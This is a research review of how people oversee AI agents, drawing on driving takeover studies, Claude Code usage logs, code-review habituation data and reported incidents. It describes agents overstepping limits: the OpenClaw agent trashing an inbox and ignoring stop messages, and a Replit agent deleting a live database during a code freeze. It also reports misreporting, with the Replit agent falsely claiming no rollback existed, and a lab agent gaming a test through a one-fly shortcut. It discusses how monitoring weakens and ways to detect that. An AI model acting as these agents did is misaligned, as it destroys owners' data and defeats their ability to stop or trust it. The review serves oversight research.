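Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that results improve when drivers have some extra time to respond, but get worse when they have too much. Drivers may ignore an early warning because it can look like a false alarm. The review proposes that the car predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer. An assistant could likewise adjust how long it holds an email before sending it.

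In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers on real roads, where drivers supervised systems that controlled speed and steering. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. So drivers often don't wait for a warning, at least when they can see the road and feel the car moving.

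In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, the number of seconds before the two would hit if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took control. Similarly, an agent may complete a few more actions after its owner presses stop. The recordings include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

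### What carries over to a spoken assistant

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people catch and stop a full-duplex assistant's wrong actions during a conversation. DuplexAct and similar benchmarks test when the model speaks or falls silent. The Sidecar study tested people who could read about an agent's decisions while they waited for it, and Tang and colleagues used recordings. Any claim about how well people catch a spoken assistant's wrong actions therefore has to combine results from other settings.

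Even research on text-based agents has this difficulty. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks with indirect measures, or on theory without observation. People who spend an hour checking work for planted errors don't have a colleague waiting for it, and they haven't spent six months learning to trust the agent.

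Complacency is the finding most likely to apply to the manager, because it appeared when people had several tasks and a reliable automatic system, and the manager has both. Tang and colleagues saw people's attention narrow, and this could be worse in speech because a listener hears one option at a time and can't glance at the alternatives. If the assistant says, "I'll let the printer know it's the fourteenth," the manager has to remember without a reminder that the date was only raised as a question.

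The results on driver warnings may partly apply here. Sound and vibration reached drivers faster than a visual signal, which is another reason not to announce an urgent action with a small badge. But the drivers weren't trying to listen to a customer at the same time. A vibration on the manager's wrist would not compete with the conversation, though the manager couldn't tell from it what was wrong.

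The driving times probably don't apply to assistants, because an assistant's owner also has to work out whether the action matches what they wanted. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study took about four minutes to recognise a wrong answer, roughly 85 times as long as the average takeover in the driving studies. The manager would need less time to check a one-line email about a remark they had just heard, but perhaps more to check a file that the background model had been editing since the start of the call.

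Researchers who test whether people catch wrong actions during a real conversation would have to count the correct actions people stopped as well as the wrong ones, because someone who stops everything catches every error. They would also need far more than 12 participants. If people caught 14% of wrong actions with one design and 30% with another, a study with one wrong action per person would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

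## Records of how people oversee agents in daily use

Developers' logs cover far more people than any of these experiments, and the people in them are doing their own work. Researchers can count how often users approve or refuse an action or interrupt the agent, but they usually can't count the wrong actions users should have stopped, because nobody planted the errors. If refusals fall, people may be checking less, or the agent may be making fewer mistakes. Most of these records also come from programming.

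### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers worked from grouped results.

At the time, manual approval was still Claude Code's default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

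Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises regulators not to require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and several other explanations fit the same two trends.

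One possible reason experienced users interrupt more often is that they take on harder tasks. Users interrupt more when a task is complex, and Anthropic accepts that this could explain part of the rise. In separate economic research, Anthropic found that Claude was handling more complex and more valuable tasks. The autonomy analysis breaks interruptions down by experience and by difficulty separately, so it doesn't show whether experienced users interrupt more on equally hard tasks.

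Longer turns could have the same effect. If the chance of an interruption is the same in every minute, making turns 1.8 times as long raises the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watches more closely.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the middle of February had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start.

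It's also possible that some users turn off the approval prompts and stop watching, while others keep the prompts and interrupt often. The average rates of auto-approval and interruption would then both rise, even though nobody had moved from approving to monitoring. Anthropic could check this by comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without manual approval.

Many interruptions only redirect the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause and 500,000 completed turns by why Claude stopped by itself. The table shows the most common reasons for each.

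| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
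| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only the first two reasons for interrupting suggest that the user had noticed a problem, and even those include cases where Claude lacked a fact. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a 2026 study, found a similar mixture outside programming. Some participants stepped in because an agent had made a mistake or kept repeating the same steps. Others realised only while watching that they cared which brand of toothpaste it bought. Some took over to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

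Anthropic's interpretation is partly right, because redirecting an agent is a form of control and at least some experienced users are watching. But a higher interruption rate doesn't mean that they catch a larger share of errors. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That drop could reflect either a better agent or less attentive staff.

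### Does the agent ask before people have to interrupt?

An agent that stops to ask questions needs less supervision. Anthropic found that, across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval before acting, so most of its questions had little to do with preventing harm.

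In independent logs, by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public programming projects whose developers had chosen to log their work. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two datasets cover different users and months, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. Given the conflicting results, it's unsafe to assume that an agent will usually ask before its user has to step in.

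Most corrections in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished. Users rejected the work, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Correcting work afterward is reasonably effective for code, which can sit in a project until someone decides to keep it, but not for an email that has already been sent.

Frequent corrections don't guarantee good checking either. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The projects differed in other ways, so the agent may not explain the whole gap. Still, users pushed back about equally often in both groups, and many weaknesses remained in the code they kept.

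### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic says the figure was 97% by August, and it suspects that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. The experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands is better evidence.

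Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read a plan more carefully because it is in plain language and arrives before the work starts. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single choice, a plan with 16 independent choices will draw at least one objection 39% of the time, so the same level of scrutiny could produce both a low rejection rate for single choices and a high one for plans. Users may also reject a plan simply because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger in it.

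Even so, plans seem a better use of a person's attention, because one rejection can change many later actions.

The 97% figure also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some of these commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits nearly everything.

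These figures describe Claude Code shortly before auto mode became the default. Auto mode has an automatic checker, and the realistic alternative to it then was often no check at all, rather than a person reading each prompt.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

To find out whether auto mode prevents harm in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

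Serious unintended harm, meaning harm rated 7 or higher in severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level the company tested.

The percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they don't establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious accidents. In the following example, the numbers are invented and the two modes are equally harmful.

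| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 937 | 2,562 |
| Harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The whole difference here comes from extra false alarms in auto mode, which could happen if, for example, a blocked command made a session look suspicious. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic published the percentages but not the number of sessions flagged in each mode. False alarms could also hide a benefit if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under manual approval.

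The users also differed. Before August, people had to choose auto mode, and those who did may have been more careful, worked on safer projects or belonged to companies with better backups. But they may also have left the agent running for longer, giving it more opportunities to do harm in each session, in which case the comparison would understate the checker's benefit.

Grading adds another uncertainty because a user who clicks "approve" has agreed to an action but may not have asked for it, and the grade depends on how much weight the model gives that click. If the model treats approvals inconsistently, it will misclassify manual sessions more often than automatic ones.

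To measure the causal effect, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to the two modes at random, then grade a random sample of all sessions without telling the grader which mode each had used. The existing comparison is consistent with the experiment on paid testers and makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't show how many accidents the checker prevented.

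### Reviewers of agent-written code

Unlike approval prompts, which come before an action, code review comes after the agent has done the work but before it becomes part of the finished product. In open-source projects, an agent submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a person decides whether to accept it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether reviewers become less careful with experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025.

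When reviews are ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, the study's headline increase of 14.5 percentage points. These rates are much lower than those for approval prompts, partly because reviewers can comment without approving or rejecting. Comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones gives a smaller increase, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This comparison is more reliable because prolific reviewers may dominate the last tenth. About half the reviewers approved more often over time, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

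Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, an average of 0.79 per review, down from 1.01. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drop in comments. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, because someone with good reasons to trust the agent might approve more but would still inspect the code as thoroughly.

More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily show that reviewers are reading less carefully. Reviewers usually comment when they find something to change, so if the agents' code improved, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of it and comment less.

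General leniency among reviewers can't explain the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests, because the approval rate for people's requests fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and the approval rate in these fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rate for agents' requests rose from 30.7% to about 10 percentage points above the human rate. But this compares groups of reviewers month by month, and only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods for a comparison of the same individuals.

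The main alternative explanation for the increase in approval is that the agents improved, and all four agents studied in detail received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues argue against this because the typical size of a pull request didn't shrink, so reviews weren't getting easier in that respect. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas improved agents should have helped new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The increase was also clear only for GitHub Copilot, and the results for the other three agents were compatible with no change.

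Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the agent's work waited before anyone opened it, so the rise probably reflects a growing backlog rather than slower reading. A fall in scrutiny is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the quality of the code that reviewers approved.

Even alert reviewers cannot catch everything an agent does by reviewing its code. An agent can run a command or read a secret without leaving any trace in the code it submits (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

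### Agents outside programming

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. Others resembled the work of always-on agents, such as watching an email account for urgent messages, sending meeting reminders and regularly checking computer systems. Claude rated these among the most autonomous in the sample but scored them low on risk.

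A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions. Since the researchers saw each action in isolation, they couldn't tell whether anyone later noticed a mistake or stopped the agent.

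*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, gives some idea of the burden on people with several agents. By August 2026, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of these employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars. Agents spent 80% of the time in sessions waiting for a person, though some of them may have been waiting for a new task rather than for approval.

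Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this and similar "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. These employees work at an AI company and are probably better at building such tools than most owners of an always-on assistant.

None of these records measures how people oversee a spoken assistant, and the usual counts would be hard to interpret for one. A programmer who interrupts Claude Code means to stop its work, but people interrupt speech for many other reasons, including to agree. A useful log for the meeting assistant would record when it announced each action, when the manager objected and whether the objection came before the action took effect.

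### Detecting and countering weakened oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It also describes a feedback loop that could arise if developers train agents on users' approvals. A tired user who approves anything that sounds confident would reward the agent for sounding confident, which may make later versions even harder to check.

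*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that organisations detect the problem by tracking how people review. The last column of the table gives an innocent explanation for each warning sign.

| What to track | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | It falls, or doesn't rise for more complex work | The reviewer has become quicker |
| Disagreement with the agent | It declines over time | The agent has improved |
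| Requests for more information | They don't increase when the stakes do | The agent already supplied the information |
| The agent's style | It becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires | The tasks have changed |
| Planted errors, called canaries | The reviewer misses them | The error was unusually hard to spot |

Canaries are the most informative, because the organisation knows the right answer. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers had tired or agents had improved, but planted errors in the code could have shown which. However, detecting a change takes many canaries. Suppose reviewers' catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers during a session. An organisation would need about 100 canaries before the drop and 100 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one prompt in 100 is a canary, that means 20,000 prompts. A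 large team could manage this, but the method couldn't reliably assess one person.

Yu and colleagues suggest a simpler check: a second person inspects the work after someone has approved many requests in a row. This suits code review, where approvals are less common. It would work badly for Claude Code's prompts, because at a 97% approval rate, about a fifth of 50-prompt runs would contain no refusals by chance.

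*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that an employer could use tracking data to judge staff, and that reviewers who know short reviews look bad can leave a prompt open for 30 seconds without reading it. The paper leaves open how best to handle these risks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish figures on how well people can oversee its agents on the company's own systems and intervene. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measures.

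Some of the countermeasures are up to employers, who can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for the number of requests they clear. Employers can also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and could respond to a missed canary with a break or retraining. Few of these measures would help someone whose assistant manages a private inbox, because nobody else is there to take over the reviewing.

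Developers can build other measures into the assistant itself. It can group related actions so that the person reviews them together, or ask the person what assumption their approval rests on. It can also ask for the person's own view before showing its recommendation, so that they don't simply agree with it. Many of the paper's ideas come from earlier research on automation, but nobody has tested the whole set on AI agents, and people may dislike the extra effort.

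In the meeting, the assistant could hold the email to the printer until the call ends and then ask the manager, "What launch date did the customer agree to?" If it asked "Move brochure delivery to the 14th?" instead, the manager could approve the change without thinking. To answer the first question, the manager has to remember what the customer said, and may realise that the customer hadn't agreed to a date.

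## Incidents and fieldwork

Logs can show that a user interrupted an agent, but they rarely show whether the interruption came in time. Some agent owners have publicly described their own failures. Two of these accounts are detailed enough for readers to examine separately whether the agent waited for approval, whether the owner could stop it, and whether the owner could undo the damage.

### The OpenClaw inbox

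OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began moving mail to the trash without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot, in which the agent ran a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Yue messaged it four times from her phone, but it carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

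Yue blamed the agent's failure to defer to her on compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the agent had lost her instruction as a result. This is plausible, but Yue left another cause open. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, and thought she might have missed one. The agent's later apology for breaking her rule doesn't settle the cause, because Yue had just reminded it of the rule when she asked what had happened.

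Under either explanation, the only safeguard against the agent deleting mail was an instruction in a chat. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her mail, it could not have deleted anything even if it forgot the instruction. Afterwards, the agent saved the rule in a memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that such a file effectively survives compaction, but the model still has to obey it.

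The stop commands probably failed because the program's code did not recognize their wording. Before a change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program treated a chat message as a stop command only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The notes for version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw (2026) released soon after the incident, list a wider set of phrases. The table applies both rules to Yue's messages.

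| Time | Yue's message | Stop command before the change? | Stop command in version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The single word "stop" would probably have worked. This is an inference, because Yue didn't say in her posts which version she was running and the code change doesn't mention her. But anyone can test it by installing the old version and typing the same messages.

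It's less clear what happened to the messages after the program failed to recognise them. According to OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, ordinary messages sent during a run guide the agent from the next time the program calls the model. If the February version did the same, the model received "Do not do that" and kept deleting, which would be another failure of deference. If that version held messages until the run ended, the model didn't receive them in time. A developer would fix the first problem by changing the model or limiting its permissions, and the second by changing how the program queues messages.

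OpenClaw still requires a stop phrase to be the whole message. This prevents a request such as "stop by the shop's website and check the price" from ending a run, but people in a hurry don't keep to a list of set phrases. In the project manager's meeting, "No, stop, she was only asking" would not count as a stop command under the same rule. An assistant that hears this should pause before working out what it means.

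The current help page also gives a separate command for ending background processes, but the owner has to ask the agent to run it, which is a weak safeguard when the agent is the problem. Yue could perhaps have used her mail account's security settings to cut off the agent's access without its cooperation.

Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and was still typing at 6:03. The delay in stopping the agent came from getting it to halt rather than from noticing the problem.

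Yue could probably have undone the deletions, because the command visible in the screenshot moved messages to the bin, where mail services usually keep them for some weeks. The published accounts leave unclear whether she did, and they differ about the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says it only attempted to delete them. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a technology conference in March that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", but the command in the screenshot was narrower.

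### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin's complaint was about the database, though Windows Central describes the loss as a "code base". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this should never be possible.

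Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody was to change anything. As in Yue's case, the rule existed only as an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. The reason the agent ran the command is unknown. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without having access to the cause.

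Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards, so this was not a case of a stop command failing. A better stop button probably wouldn't have helped, because a single command can delete a database in moments. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, which protects the live data even when nobody is watching.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit could not roll the database back. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, but the false information had nearly stopped him. The agent may have had no reliable information about Replit's backups. Windows Central describes it as lying to cover its tracks, but Lemkin's posts show only that its statements were false, not that it intended to deceive him.

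An owner can avoid this problem if the backup system, rather than the agent, reports which copies exist and offers to restore them. The owner most needs this information just after the agent has made a serious mistake, when there is least reason to rely on the agent's answer.

### A test of agents exceeding their authority

Yue and Lemkin each told an agent not to act, but it acted anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when agents do this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, turned each into a test task, and made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

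Each task consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completion, and one or more actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent is authorized to read the forum but not to post a reply from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

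An action counted even if it did no harm. If a user asks which emails to delete and the agent deletes some worthless promotions, it has still made a decision the user had kept for themselves. The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible to test whether the agents would hold back by themselves.

The researchers ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI judge examined every run, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with a human reviewer 97 times about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate.

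Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so checking only whether the task was done would have missed these violations. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference, but the test doesn't establish this.

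Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents decided when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where the limits on their authority were easy to see. To isolate the effect of asking, the researchers would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs and not in others.

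The simulated user was also unusually good at reviewing agents' proposals. It was always available, never got tired, and refused every forbidden action an agent proposed. Having agents ask before acting would provide less protection if the person reviewing their requests were less careful.

The 19.2% figure is better suited to comparing agents on the same difficult tasks, and is not an estimate of how often they overstep in daily use. Every task was based on a known failure and contained some pressure to repeat it. Everyday work probably includes many tasks without that pressure, which would make the everyday rate lower. But the everyday rate could also be higher, because the tasks were short and the judge checked only for actions listed in advance, so it missed any other overstepping.

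### How programmers decide what to allow

A person can also give an agent more permission than a task needs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 on the same subjects. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

The survey respondents judged requests mainly by what the agent wanted to do and where it would do it.

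| More likely to allow if | Share | Would never allow | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would only read | 98.1% | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| It was working in an isolated environment | 82.2% | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| The request had clear limits | 81.3% | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| They trusted the tool or its maker | 57.0% | Deleting files | 23.4% |

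Most respondents would therefore refuse the access that an always-on assistant needs to manage an inbox. But they were answering as users of programming agents, which seldom need that access, and some may grant it to an assistant they have chosen for that purpose.

Some interviewees also approved requests for reasons that had little to do with the request. One stopped paying attention because the agent kept asking for similar things. Another often approved requests in a rush to deliver something. A third objected that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. About one in three survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system that learns from past approvals could treat those given out of fatigue as preferences and start approving the same actions automatically.

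Nearly half the respondents said they read requests carefully. They may have overstated their care, since few of Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command when one appeared. The two groups differ, so the comparison can't show by how much, but it is a reason not to treat the answers as a measure of what people do.

Some agents stayed within their permissions and still did more than the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introduction. A permission check would not have flagged either case, because the users had allowed the access. They had relied on the agent to infer how much of that access the task required.

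Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A refusal can mean "don't use this command", which leaves the agent free to look for another way, or "don't do this at all", but most approval prompts have only one button for both. If the manager refuses to let the assistant email the printer, the assistant shouldn't make the same change through the printer's website.

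Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how. They base this on interviews in which people considered whether they could recover from a mistake. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally. The survey had no question about whether people wanted this information in prompts. Respondents did ask for a lasting record of the agent's activity (57.9%) and finer control over its permissions (56.1%).

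### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks and tests whether they complete them in a way that scientists would accept. Most programmers can at least run an agent's code to see if it works. Scientists also need to know that the agent used a sound method, which makes a correct-looking result harder to accept.

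People can oversee an agent by steering it before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterwards. In the laboratory, an audit found an error that was not visible in the final numbers. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed.

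The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer. To do this, they needed a usable record of the run and someone who knew the laboratory's method. An assistant could make a similar mistake in an office, for example by copying the correct delivery date from an outdated document. The manager would see nothing wrong until the assistant used the document again and the date was no longer correct.

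Auditing every run this way takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, showed how a few well-chosen signs could replace a full record for live monitoring. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, a scientist can see at a glance that something has gone wrong early in the analysis. Another graph shows the speed above which a leg counts as moving.

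But these graphs can't reveal every error. The agents use one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the graph still looks right. Quick visual checks are good for catching large errors but can give false reassurance about small ones.

This is also weaker evidence about live supervision than it first appears, because the team ran its agents under fixed conditions and examined the results afterwards instead of watching them continuously. Ryo's graphs show what a person might monitor, but not how well anyone monitors it while an agent is working.

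To steer an agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it in advance. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added steps, file conventions and helper code. The agent had to guess the method when it had too little guidance, but when it had too much, the team worried that they had "smuggled" the solution into the instructions and were no longer testing the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used more computing with the maximal one.

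Instructions that contain the answer are less of a worry outside a benchmark, because a manager would be happy to have them. But someone still has to foresee what could go wrong and write it down, and a manager who could list every remark the assistant might misunderstand would have little need for an assistant that listens to the meeting.

Passi and Singh argue that effective intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, and that developers too often add a pause button without providing the rest. The proxy fly supports their argument, because nobody would have known to press pause. Yue, by contrast, could see what the agent was doing and knew she wanted it to stop, but the control didn't respond to her words.

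### What cases can show about causes and rates

A single case can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how it happened. OpenClaw's code is strong evidence that the wording of Yue's messages mattered, and Lemkin's successful rollback proves that the agent's statement about recovery was false. The compaction explanation is weaker, because confirming it would require the session's full log and, ideally, repeated runs with and without compaction.

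Interviews reveal causes that aren't in the logs, such as a deadline or uncertainty about what "deny" covers. But people don't always know why they clicked a button, and they may leave out reasons that make them look careless.

Neither method can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there are for each reported failure. If people start 100,000 agent runs a day, one in a million goes badly wrong, and every failure reaches the news, there will be a story about every ten days. There would be just as many stories if failures were a thousand times more common, at one run in a thousand, but only one failure in a thousand reached the news.

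A rising count of incidents does not by itself show that agents are failing more often. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold. Forty-two of them came to light in the four months before the article appeared at the end of October. That is about seven times the earlier monthly pace, but people may have been using agents seven times as much, or reporting failures more readily. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, so the record will also have missed many of the most recent ones.

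The practitioner study had a defined but non-random sample. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. The laboratory was a single site that specialised in testing agents, so its staff were probably more alert to shortcuts than most people who use an agent to finish their own work.

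### The call to withdraw open-ended agents

In October 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called for open-ended agents to be withdrawn. The incidents give this position some support. Yue works on AI safety and still lost control of an agent, so it seems unreasonable to expect an ordinary owner to do better. Agents can also harm people who never chose to use one, such as someone whose private message an assistant forwards.

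Others think narrower permissions and better ways to intervene would be enough. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, proposes that an assistant receive only the access each task requires, and that permission to read an inbox not automatically include permission to send from it. Companies would decide before launch who investigates an unauthorised action, who can halt the agent and how to compensate the user. Independent testers would keep checking that assistants ask before acting and disconnect fully when told to.

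Both incidents partly support this reply. Read-only access would have protected Yue's mail, and a separate live database would have protected Lemkin's records. Neither measure requires withdrawing the agent, and both work even if the model ignores its instructions.

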